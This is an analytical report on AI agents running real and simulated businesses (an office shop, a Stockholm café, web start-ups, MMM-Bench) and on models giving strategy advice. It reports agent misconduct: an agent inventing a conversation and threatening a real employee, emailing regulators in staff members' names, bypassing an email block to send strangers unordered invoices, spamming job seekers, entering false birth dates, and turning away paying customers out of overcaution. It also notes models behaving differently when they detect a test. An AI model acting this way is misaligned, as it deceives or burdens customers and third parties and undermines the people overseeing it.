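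The losses on Kalshi come from only eight weeks of trading, and the six agents chose from the same markets, so they may have shared some bad luck. Forecasting tests produce evidence faster because an agent can answer hundreds of separate questions in a few months, while a portfolio of large US stocks is closer to a single bet on the market.

### Where good forecasts stop paying

Current agents can use live information to make better forecasts, but the evidence that they can trade profitably on those forecasts is weak. Forecasting about as well as the market, as the leaders in FABench did, is a strong result, but it gives an agent no reliable reason to trade. An agent that trades anyway should expect to lose a little after trading costs, and choosing bets or stakes poorly can turn that small loss into a large one.

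A business can use forecasts that would be worthless to a trader. The drinks machine operator isn't betting against other people's estimates of a price war, so an estimate only as good as theirs can still improve the order. The estimate doesn't always have to be very accurate. If the true chance of a price cut is 60%, an operator who estimates 25% still correctly orders 50 cans, because both figures are above the 20% threshold. If the true chance is 25%, an estimate of 15% is a much smaller error, but it leads the operator to order 75 cans, which costs an average of $1.25 per delivery.

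Calibration matters for such decisions because the operator compares the probability itself with a threshold. FABench measured calibration by grouping forecasts of similar size and comparing the average forecast in each group with how often the events happened. The average gap was 11 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 6 for GPT-6 Astra, although their index scores were less than one point apart. Agents with nearly equal index scores can therefore give probabilities that differ considerably in reliability.

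## What happens when agents run real businesses?

Most agents that run real businesses lose money. The main exception is an office shop run by Anthropic's models, which largely stopped losing money after months of new tools, stricter procedures and model upgrades. In the latest test, three of the strongest models started 15 online businesses at the end of November 2026, and all 15 lost money. The agents could open a shop, take payments and fill orders, but they found few buyers and often spent more on finding a buyer than the sale was worth.

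### A fridge in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set prices, placed orders and answered customers on Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without the agent's knowledge, also played the wholesaler.

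Claudius was good at finding suppliers but bad at setting prices. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Selling a large batch at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had it for free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out.

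Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up almost all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too eager to please. Slow feedback can't explain this mistake, because the employee had pointed it out directly.

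On 31 March, during the long run, Claudius also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then attributed the whole episode to an April Fool's joke and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

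Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the following months. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 took over the shop, which expanded to New York and London. The agent could now always see what it had paid for an item, check prices and delivery times in a web browser, keep records on its customers, and collect payment before ordering. Weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared.

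Anthropic considers mandatory procedures among the most effective changes. Claudius now had to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them to a customer. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became realistic.

Adding a manager helped less. A second agent, Seymour Cash, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Unlike discounts, these give up all the revenue from a sale. Cash also approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, much as the Arizona State group would expect of a model that checks its own work. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and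 other branded goods, was more useful because it had a separate job.

The models, tools and instructions all changed over the same period, and employees grew tired of pressing for deals, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. People still approved every purchase and had to rescue the agents from bad agreements. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shop was also easy to exploit. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

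Even so, the improvement is evidence that agents can handle the buying, pricing and restocking that Vending-Bench 2 simulates. The shop had a big advantage over most new businesses because its customers already worked in the building and knew about it.

### A café in Stockholm

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge. Mona ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Human baristas made the coffee and took instructions over Slack.

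The agent, Mona, set up the café well. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that it read the lease and listed urgent tasks, including registering the food business and paying a $13,000 deposit. It advertised jobs, reviewed applications and hired two baristas. It also sold 300 free-coffee vouchers to one customer for $952, and charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after the company for three months. The café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks. That figure is revenue, so it does not support the headline's claim that business "boomed".

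Mona handled daily operations worse. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to pay for expensive emergency deliveries. It placed ten orders with another supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. It also emailed city regulators in the names of two employees.

Some purchases made no sense for this café. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff warned that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed some of the odd orders on the model's limited context window, which no longer included its earlier purchases. This could explain repeat orders, but not the eggs, because avoiding that mistake required only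 information about the kitchen's equipment.

By May, the café had sold about $5,700 of food and drink, and Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that less than $5,000 of the budget remained. Landymore blames needless supplies, but gloves and napkins are unlikely to account for most of the missing $16,000. If the $13,000 deposit came out of the same budget, it would explain most of the drop, and the landlord would normally return it. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports a $6,000 loss under Gemini, which Andon Labs then replaced with a GPT model.

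The later results are more worrying than the early spending. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. The café had averaged about $330 a day in its first two weeks, partly because of curiosity and perhaps the two special deals. Ten sales at $10 each would bring in $100, which would have to cover rent and wages as well as the model. By then the café's main problem was a lack of customers, which remained unsolved after seven months. A human manager might also have failed, and we can't tell from one café how much the agent was to blame.

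Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, which another agent runs, seems to have the same problem. According to a September Slashdot headline, the shop has no customers and is losing money fast.

### An unlocked computer and no rules

Bottleneck Labs gave its agents much more freedom in two trials. In the first, *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model had 24 hours, a Mac with administrator access, and GutCheck, a working iPhone app with 61 users. Its only instruction was to grow the business as much as possible.

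The agent made some sensible changes to the app's code but decided its time was better spent finding users. It then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise. It couldn't post on forums because the websites blocked automated visitors, and login errors kept it out of Apple's and Meta's advertising systems. It sent a lot of unwanted e-mail to people who had tested the app. It also paid $99.50 for 50 testers and set up the campaign to encourage them to buy the product, in effect paying people to become customers.

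In the last 12 hours, the agent changed the app's price six times. It began with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ended by making the app free. A lower price can help when people look at a product and decide not to buy it, but hardly anyone was looking at this one. The agent finished with 66 users and no new revenue.

The second trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They sent 2,797 e-mails and again earned nothing from customers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check the quality of people's software. When its e-mail provider blocked it from sending more messages, it switched to invoices, because the payment company Stripe would e-mail those itself. It sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. xAI's Grok 4.5 sent another $81 in invoices, and Bottleneck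 Labs cancelled all the invoices from both models.

Grok's main business was rewriting CVs. It collected e-mail addresses from a public thread where people were looking for work and sent them offers. One recipient, who got about three a day, complained publicly. Most of the other agents did very little. Almost all of them spent most of the time asleep, and Meta's Muse chose to sleep for more than 40 hours in a row.

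The reported losses combine two kinds of cost:

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and time | 1 for 24 hours | 7 for 72 hours |
| Cash at the start | $350.00 | $2,100.00 |
| Cash at the end | $250.50 | $1,740.20 |
| Fall in cash | $99.50 | $359.80 |
| Reported loss | $447 | Nearly $3,200 |
| Revenue from customers | $0 | $0 |

In the second trial, the difference is the roughly $2,800 cost of running the models. Running costs probably also explain the missing $347.50 in the first trial, where the fall in cash exactly matches the price of the testers. Including these costs is reasonable, since a real owner would have to pay them, but it means that most of the reported loss did not come from bad business decisions. The agents in the second trial spent only about $51 each from their accounts. The false invoices are not part of the loss.

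### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs banned this kind of spam in its Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench). On 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and e-mail. The agents could also start other agents to help them.

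The agents could not contact strangers to make sales, and they had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours. They also had to sell something a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot. The test officially allowed no human help, but the boundary is unclear because Astra filed 21 requests for help and Neon did some tasks itself that the other models passed to a person.

The losses and sales in the table come from Andon Labs, and the revenue from Faisal. Total spending is the revenue plus the loss.

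| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of each business | Same Day Funeral Programs: $503 (2 sales) | Gathered Portrait: $254 | DayRun Print: $311 |
| | Santa Picked Up: $177 (4 sales) | Jolly Take: $81 | Giltpost: $303 |
| | Rescheck Desk: $134 (4 sales) | Nolan Drawing Office: $64 | Hearthwish: $273 |
| | Translated by Tomorrow: $104 (1 sale) | Shack Atlas: $30 | ClearLoad: $265 (1 sale) |
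| | Tacky & Bright: $95 | Exhibit Volume: $18 | Pine & Crew: $130 |
| Average loss | $203 | $89 | $256 |
| Total revenue | $698 | $0 | $128 |
| Total spending | $1,711 | $447 | $1,410 |

The rules shaped what the agents sold. Several of the names suggest speed, and Fable's best sellers were documents that people need in a hurry. It earned $338 from funeral programmes and $316 from energy-compliance reports that builders need to get a permit. All 12 sales in the test came through Google Ads. An agent that can't write to anyone has few other ways to attract visitors to a three-day-old website.

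Fable's businesses failed by very different margins. The permit business spent about $450 and sold its reports for $79 on average, so two more orders would have covered its costs if filling them had cost nothing extra. The funeral business spent about $841 to win two orders worth $169 each, and needed three more on the same assumption. Santa Picked Up and the translation business together took about $44 from five sales. Each Santa order brought in less than $11, while the business spent at least $44 to win it, so selling more would have increased the loss unless the cost of finding each customer fell by about three quarters.

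About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, while Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, almost enough to cover the $1,711 Fable spent. The comparison is rough, because the human figure may come mostly from established shops that customers already trust. But it suggests that an ordinary conversion rate would have brought Fable close to breaking even without making it much money.

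Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses. It also read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including one who wanted a Santa actor who was available in time. Andon Labs, quoted by Faisal, concluded that Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". An agent that really did nothing would have kept its whole $5,000 and beaten all three models.

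Neon spent more than three times as much as Astra but made only one sale. Fable spent about $156 per sale, and at that rate Neon's spending would have produced about nine. Neon also promised customers things it did not yet have, and twice entered invented birth dates in sign-up forms. When a form required a birth date, Fable refused to enter a false one. With only five businesses per model, the ranking of the three could easily change in another run.

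These losses exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. If each business had cost as much per hour to run as the average agent in Bottleneck Labs' second trial, the total running cost would be more than $6,000, over twice the combined loss of $2,742. The models and software were different, so the true cost could be very different. Andon Labs' view that models are getting close to running a profitable business on their own looks optimistic, because Fable earned back only about 41 cents of each dollar it spent, even without counting the cost of running the model.

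### Why simulated profits did not carry over

The same developers' models do well in simulations. GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 in September, but a later version sold nothing when it ran a real business. GPT-5.6 Sol allows a more direct comparison because the same model was tested in both settings. It made a large profit in Vending-Bench 2 and in its best run of CEO-Bench, but earned nothing in Bottleneck Labs' two real-business trials.

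Differences in running time explain part of the gap. The simulated businesses ran for a year or more, long enough to earn back heavy early spending. A new web shop has to pay for advertising before it has reviews, regular customers or a place in search results, so a good investment might look like a loss after only 77 hours. More time would probably have helped the permit business, which was two orders short, but it can't make a business profitable if it pays $44 to win an $11 order. The café was still losing money after seven months.

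Too much caution explains why Astra sold nothing but not why the other agents lost money, since Fable and Neon spent freely and lost more. Whether caution is a mistake also depends on how much time is left, because knowledge about demand is worth more the longer an agent can use it. An agent with a year left should be willing to lose a few hundred dollars to learn which of five products people want. With three days left, the same experiment may never pay for itself, so it was defensible for Astra to spend little, but not to turn away customers who were ready to pay.

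The rules of MMM-Bench must have reduced the agents' sales. They banned writing to strangers, which is how many new businesses find their first customers, and the 24-hour limit ruled out most physical goods that need making. Bottleneck Labs' agents had no such rules and did even worse. They were mostly older models with less money, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives little reason to think that lifting the ban would have produced profits. The spam sent by Bottleneck Labs' agents got accounts blocked and annoyed recipients. In Vending-Bench 2, by contrast, agents that deceived their suppliers kept the money.

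A lack of customers best explains the results. A formula supplies the buyers in Vending-Bench 2, and buyers walked past the fridge in Anthropic's office. The café had to draw people in from the street, and its business dwindled. The web businesses started with no visitors, and the seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' second trial attracted only 11 real ones between them. If each visitor had a 4% chance of buying something, the chance of no sales would be about 64%. The agents' lack of revenue is therefore almost no evidence of whether their products were any good.

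Part of this difficulty has little to do with strategy. The agent with the iPhone app planned to advertise, but websites identified it as a bot and blocked it. Its payment card also failed because of a fault in a bank's software. A person with the same plan would have got further. As more websites let agents open accounts and pay, results could improve even if agents plan no better.

Poor judgement of demand explains many of the remaining mistakes. Mona bought food that the café couldn't use, Neon kept paying for advertisements that produced almost no orders, and GPT-5.6 Sol cut the price of an app that nobody had seen. In each case the agent had information that pointed to the mistake. A simulation can hide this weakness if demand for the product is built in, as it is when the agent only needs to keep a vending machine full. In CEO-Bench the agent must work out which customers to pursue,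 and most models lost money there too, so it gave a better warning of the real results than Vending-Bench 2 did.

Andon Labs has a method that could help distinguish between these explanations. According to ZenML, its researchers make "digital clones" by copying the state of a real business at a particular moment and continuing it as a simulation. They could restart the café from the same week with a different model, or with a reminder of every past order, and compare the results. However, the real businesses lacked customers most of all, and the customers in the copy would still be simulated.

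A trial with people would be more informative than a conversion rate from ordinary shops. Human founders could start web businesses under the rules of MMM-Bench, with the same $1,000 and 77 hours. Many would probably lose money too, and the trial would show how many. If most also ended up about $200 down, the agents' losses would reflect the difficulty of starting a business in three days more than their ability to plan.

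## How good are strategies written for people to carry out?

Language models write business advice that experts rate highly, sometimes above advice written by people. There is much less evidence that the advice suits the company that receives it, or that people who follow it earn more. Models tend to recommend the same fashionable strategies to different companies, and in several tests their advice was too cautious about moving money into new business.

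### Advising and executing

An adviser might tell the operator of the drinks machine to order only 50 cans at a time until the rival across the street has set its summer prices. The operator still has to place the orders, notice the new prices and remember why the orders were small. An agent that runs the machine must do all of this itself, so it can know the right strategy and still fail, as Claudius did with its discounts in Anthropic's office shop. An agent that checks the stock every evening could also run one machine well but give poor advice about where to put a second.

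People also choose which advice to carry out, and an owner may ignore good suggestions as well as bad ones. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) therefore separates the strategic tasks AI can do from the discretion companies give it, and argues that companies will delegate decisions only if they can also verify and supervise them.

### Ratings, right answers and results

The easiest way to judge advice is to ask experts to rate it. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) found that evaluators rated business plans edited by GPT-3.5 higher than plans written by people, by 0.14 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, an edited plan would be rated higher in about 54% of random pairings. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings don't show which ones would have worked.

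Good writing can also make a wrong answer harder to notice. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) describes a 2023 field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). GPT-4 improved the quality of their work by more than 40% on a range of tasks. On one business case that required combining messy company data, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation than those who didn't, but their write-ups still got higher marks.

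Checking advice against a known answer catches such errors, but real strategic problems seldom have one, so the designers of a test must decide what counts as good. Simulations have the same limitation because, as *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) points out, they score decisions against payoffs fixed in advance, which is different from foreseeing an uncertain outcome in the real world. The most direct method is to give advice to some business owners and not others, then compare their profits. This takes months, and the result depends on both the advice and how well the owners carry it out.

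### A chief executive with four advisers

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can turn conflicting advice into a decision. Its benchmark is also called CEO-Bench but is unrelated to the one with the 500-day software company. The model plays the head of a company with several business units and decides how much money to move between them. The finance chief worries about debt, the technology chief about what each unit can absorb, the operations chief about disruption, and the marketing chief about missed opportunities.

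Fixed rules score each plan on how well it combines the advice, whether the size of the shift suits the company, whether it accounts for past decisions, and whether it stays within the hard limits. Five models each attempted 13 scenarios once. The last column of the table averages the scenario scores in the paper's appendix.

| Model | Combining advice | Boldness | Use of history | Validity | Reported overall | Average of scenario scores |
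|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 27B | 78 | 70 | 72 | 93 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 81 | 68 | 74 | 91 | 71.9 | 74.3 |
| Qwen-Plus | 74 | 61 | 67 | 86 | 67.2 | 72.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69 | 63 | 65 | 82 | 65.8 | 63.8 |
| Nemotron 9B | 66 | 58 | 62 | 79 | 63.9 | 66.5 |

The ranking is unreliable. The overall score should be the average of the four parts, but Gemma's is 73.9 when its parts average 78.3. On the scenario scores, GPT-OSS ranks first and Claude last. It is clearer that every model was better at producing a valid plan than at choosing how much to change.

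The most common error was moving too little money, which happened in 21 of the 65 plans. In one scenario, a unit's market was growing fast, but the company had only 8.2 months of cash and a lot of debt. GPT-OSS moved 12% of the company's resources and scored 85. Nemotron moved 6% and scored 61. Claude followed the marketing chief, moved 21% and scored 54. In another scenario, the company had been funding a unit heavily, and that unit's market shrank by 35%. Claude moved only 3% and scored 35, while Qwen moved 22% and scored 88.

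Some of this apparent timidity comes from the scoring rules. They penalize moving too little in a company that needs change more heavily than moving too much in one that needs caution. To support their emphasis on boldness, Dai and colleagues cite research by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that companies that moved more capital between units over a decade created more value. That finding does not show what a company with eight months of cash should do. In the same scenario, the technology chief warned that the growing unit could absorb only 6 percentage points without new infrastructure. Gemma's 14% shift to that unit apparently broke this limit too, yet it scored 82.

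The paper also concludes that models that engage more deeply with conflicting advice act less decisively, but its scores do not support this. Models that scored higher on combining advice also tended to score higher on boldness (rank correlation 0.8). However, the boldness score measures whether a shift is the right size, so it is not a pure measure of decisiveness.

The models were small or older, had no live data, and were not compared with people. A single model played all four advisers and made the decision in one pass, so it never faced real disagreement from colleagues.

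### Consulting interviews and the Beer Game

*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison between advising and executing, because it tested the same agents on consulting cases, a supply-chain game and a project simulator. It ran four models in up to nine harnesses. None of the three tasks used live data.

The 423 consulting cases come from materials that business students use to practise for job interviews. The agent starts with only a short description of a client's problem. For up to 12 rounds, another model plays the interviewer and reveals further facts if the agent asks the right questions. A judge model then scores the agent's structure, use of numbers, business sense and communication from 0 to 10. On 500 transcripts, the judge's overall scores were within one point of the average human score 85% of the time.

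The Beer Game is a classic management exercise about a supply chain with a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. The agent plays the retailer for 25 weeks. Customers want 100 units a week at first and 400 from week 2. An order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the goods take two more to arrive. Each unit in stock costs 0.5 a week, and each unit customers are still waiting for costs 1.

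Suppose the retailer wants to keep 400 units in stock. A sensible-looking rule is to order this week's demand plus any shortfall from 400, including units owed to customers. The table compares this rule with one that also counts goods already on their way, assuming the supplier never runs out. Negative numbers are units owed to customers.

| Week | Stock, ignoring goods on the way | Order | Stock, counting goods on the way | Order |
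|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 700 | 100 | 1,300 |
| 3 | −200 | 1,000 | −200 | 400 |
| 4 | −500 | 1,300 | −500 | 400 |
| 5 | −200 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| 6 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 7 | 1,300 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 8 | 1,900 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 14 | −100 | 900 | 400 | 400 |

The first rule orders the same missing units again every week until they arrive. Stock then climbs to almost five times the target, the retailer stops ordering, and by week 14 the shelves are empty again. The second rule places one large order and then returns to normal. Over 25 weeks, the first rule costs about 10,800 and the second about 5,200, excluding a minimum charge for stock.

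The table below gives the range of results across harnesses for each model.

| Model | Consulting score | Beer Game cost (lower is better) | Project simulator earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.38–8.28 | 19,400–56,100 | 4.32–6.76 million |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.47–8.08 | 30,900–54,700 | 2.90–8.16 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.29–8.10 | 29,900–46,700 | 5.54–6.65 million |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.41–7.68 | 19,900–46,700 | 5.22–7.70 million |

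The agents' Beer Game costs are not directly comparable with the example, because their supplier could run out. The other companies in the chain followed fixed rules much like the first rule in the example, so they overreacted too. Yang and colleagues report neither a human score nor the best possible score, so it is hard to tell how badly the agents played. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended with the same cost, 46,700, in five of its seven harnesses. The agents may have settled on identical orders, or the software may have replaced unusable answers with a default.

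In the project simulator, the agent writes a complete plan for a consulting firm and cannot change it while the simulation runs. The agent chooses how many staff to keep, which projects to accept, when to schedule them and how much risk to take. In the sample scenario, each consultant costs 8,000 per period, whether busy or idle, and brings in 16,000 when working on the first project. At that rate, consultants must be busy half the time to cover their own cost, before the firm's other expenses.

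A model that gave good advice in a given harness did not reliably execute well in it. With a harness that stores useful solution patterns, DeepSeek-V3 got its second-best consulting score, 8.00, but its worst Beer Game result. Across the nine harnesses, the rank correlation between high consulting scores and low Beer Game costs was 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.63 for GPT-4.1. With only nine harnesses, even the correlation for GPT-4.1 could be due to chance.

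In the consulting cases, the agents were usually weakest at using numbers. All four models scored about 0.7 points lower on these cases when they criticised and revised their own answers, which fits the Arizona State group's view of self-criticism.

### A battery company that has to change

Allen and McDonald tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy. The player runs a battery company for eight years. An established battery brings in about 80% of revenue at first, but foreign competition reduces its sales around year four. A newer technology could replace it, but only after several years of steady investment. Each year, the model received the company's results and market news and returned 14 numbers for prices, sales forecasts and research spending.

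The researchers disguised the names in the Back Bay Battery simulation because it is well known. When they asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers that matched the teaching materials. None could give useful advice about the disguised version.

OpenAI's o3-mini did best, and several other models from late 2024 and early 2025 also beat the average of 249 business students. Later and generally stronger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below the students. Many of these models made good profits from the old battery but neglected the new one. GPT-5 recommended pausing all research on the new technology partly because it would take so long to pay off, though in this simulation that delay is the reason to start early.

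The score partly reflects what the researchers chose to reward. It gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, but the models did not know this. A model that took profit as its goal would therefore look like a poor strategist. Allen and McDonald tested this by telling the models to focus on the new technology. GPT-5 improved only slightly, so a misunderstood goal can't explain all of its weakness. o3-mini, whose strategy had been good without the instruction, spent too much on the new technology, lost money and often got fired early.

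The students had an advantage because their course covered this kind of dilemma. The results also do not cover models released in 2026.

Dai and colleagues cite Allen and McDonald's study and one by Stoeber and colleagues (2026) as evidence that models write coherent strategies but adapt poorly, respond weakly to competitors and struggle to make their strategies distinctive. Allen and McDonald's results support only part of that summary. In their simulation, models failed to prepare for a changing market, but there was no rival player, so the study can't show how well models respond to competitors.

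### The same advice for different companies

Dai and colleagues report that Stoeber and colleagues found "strategic conformity", a tendency for models to favour conventional strategies. *AI-Driven Analyses of Entrepreneurship Research Methods and Institutional Pressures*, a seminar announcement from the Norwegian business school NHH, appears to describe an early stage of the project. The researchers put models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under pressure from rules, competitors' behaviour and professional norms, and recorded whether the models conformed or resisted.

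In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked several models to choose between opposing strategies on seven common business questions. Whatever the company, the models mostly chose to stand out rather than compete on price, to help workers rather than replace them, and to pursue long-term rather than short-term goals. More detail about the company changed some answers but did not remove the bias. Changing the order of the options also had a large effect, which suggests some of these preferences are weak.

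Good advice may lose its value when everyone follows it. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) discusses strategies that create value and that no current or potential competitor is using. Suppose a railway station offers $300 a day in profit to whoever sells drinks there, while each of several offices offers $60. "Go to the station" is excellent advice for one operator. If six operators follow it and share the profit equally, each earns $50 and would have earned more at an office. An expert who rates each plan separately cannot see this problem.

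Models don't always agree, though. In Dai and colleagues' scenario with the indebted company, the share of resources moved ranged from 6% to 21% depending on the model. In Civilization, different models favoured different routes to victory. The evidence that models agree is strongest when they choose between two broad management ideas.

### When the user pushes back

A manager who questions a model's recommendation may not get a better one. Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, asked models to recommend a price for a product when the user had already suggested one. According to CRA's article of the same name (2026), the study collected 350,000 recommendations from two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When asked only "Are you sure?", Claude often replaced its recommendation with the user's price, even when that price was implausible.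 GPT-5.4 Mini changed its answer more cautiously.

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports the opposite problem in a study of 244 BCG consultants. When the consultants challenged an analysis, the model argued harder instead of reconsidering, appealing to its credibility, to logic and to emotion. In both cases, the user learns little about whether the original advice was right. Asking again in a new conversation, without suggesting a price, would be a better check.

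Models may also react too little to facts that should change their advice. Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, compared one open-weight model before and after alignment, the training that makes a model follow its developer's instructions and values. The aligned version was much less able to change a business recommendation when the context gave good reason to. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid as the aligned version. Park adds that a company choosing a model also takes on its developer's priorities among groups such as customers, workers and shareholders.

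### What happens to people who get the advice

Most experiments with human users measure only the quality of their work or predictions. Allen and McDonald describe a field experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on product ideas, some with help from GPT-4. Experts rated the solutions produced with GPT-4 higher by 0.37 standard deviations. If the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen solution produced with GPT-4 would be rated above one produced without it about 60% of the time. The experiment did not follow the products to market. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people predicted how start-ups would do. Using a language model changed how they thought about the problem but did not significantly change their accuracy.

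In a 2023 trial in Kenya, Otis and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the others an ordinary business guide. After several months, the adviser had made no clear difference to average business performance. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained roughly 15% to 20%, depending on the analysis, while those who were struggling did about 8% to 10% worse. The struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems.

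The Kenyan adviser had no live data about local prices, suppliers or competitors. A current agent could look up a wholesaler's price before recommending a larger order, so the size of these effects may be a poor guide to what such an agent would achieve. The difference between the two groups may persist even with a current agent, because an owner would still have to decide which suggestions suit the business and find the money to carry them out.

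## What these tests can and cannot show

Current tests can show that agents usually lose money when they start a business, but most include too few runs to show which agent is best. A final balance doesn't show whether an agent earned the money honestly, and some of the newest models behave differently when they identify a situation as a test. More runs would settle the rankings, but solving the other problems requires different tests.

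### Fifteen losses and three averages

In MMM-Bench, the test with 15 real businesses, GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with $203 and Gemini 4 Neon with $256. Each average covers only five businesses, and the losses Andon Labs lists vary widely, from $18 to $254 for Astra and from $95 to $503 for Fable.

The standard error estimates how much the gap between two averages would typically vary if researchers repeated the test. It depends on the variance of each model's losses (s²) and the number of businesses per model (n):

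standard error = √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

The variance is about 9,109 for Astra and 29,225 for Fable, so the standard error of the gap between them is √(9,109/5 + 29,225/5), or about $88. The last column of the table comes from a separate check that, for each pair of models, pools their ten losses, splits them into two groups of five in all 252 possible ways, and counts how often the gap between the groups is at least as large as the observed gap.

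| Models compared | Gap in average loss | Standard error | Random splits with a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra and Fable | $113 | $88 | 25% |
| Astra and Neon | $167 | $54 | 1.6% |
| Fable and Neon | $54 | $83 | 60% |

Astra's lead over Fable could easily be chance, but its lead over Neon is less likely to be. A single business can also change a model's average a lot. Without the funeral programmes business, Fable's average loss would have been $128. If losses keep varying this much, researchers would need about 24 businesses per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $113.

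Even these figures understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the businesses were independent. All 15 ran in the same few days, in what Faisal calls a holiday-skewed market, and every sale came through the same advertising platform.

The test is still large enough to support a conclusion about profit. All 15 businesses lost money, which would happen only about 5% of the time if each had an 18% chance of making money. The true chance is unlikely to be much higher than 18%, at least for these models under these rules and over 77 hours.

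Simulations have the same difficulty ranking models with close scores. On the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, Andon Labs reports an average of $11,182 ± $2,094 for Claude Opus 5 and $10,937 ± $1,181 for Claude Opus 4.7. The $245 gap is too small to rank one above the other, whether the ± figures are standard deviations or standard errors.

### The best of three runs

For CEO-Bench, the simulated software company, Chen and colleagues report each model's most profitable run out of three, or its longest run if all three went bankrupt. This favours erratic models. Suppose one agent always finishes with $1 million, while another finishes with $3 million a quarter of the time and otherwise goes bankrupt. The erratic agent averages $750,000, but it has a 58% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs, so it would usually rank higher.

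The researchers also publish the number of bankruptcies, so readers can estimate the averages. The table counts a bankrupt company as worth nothing. Where more than one company survived, it gives the range of possible averages, given the result of the best run.

| Model | Best run | Bankruptcies in three runs | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 | $4.2–8.4 million |
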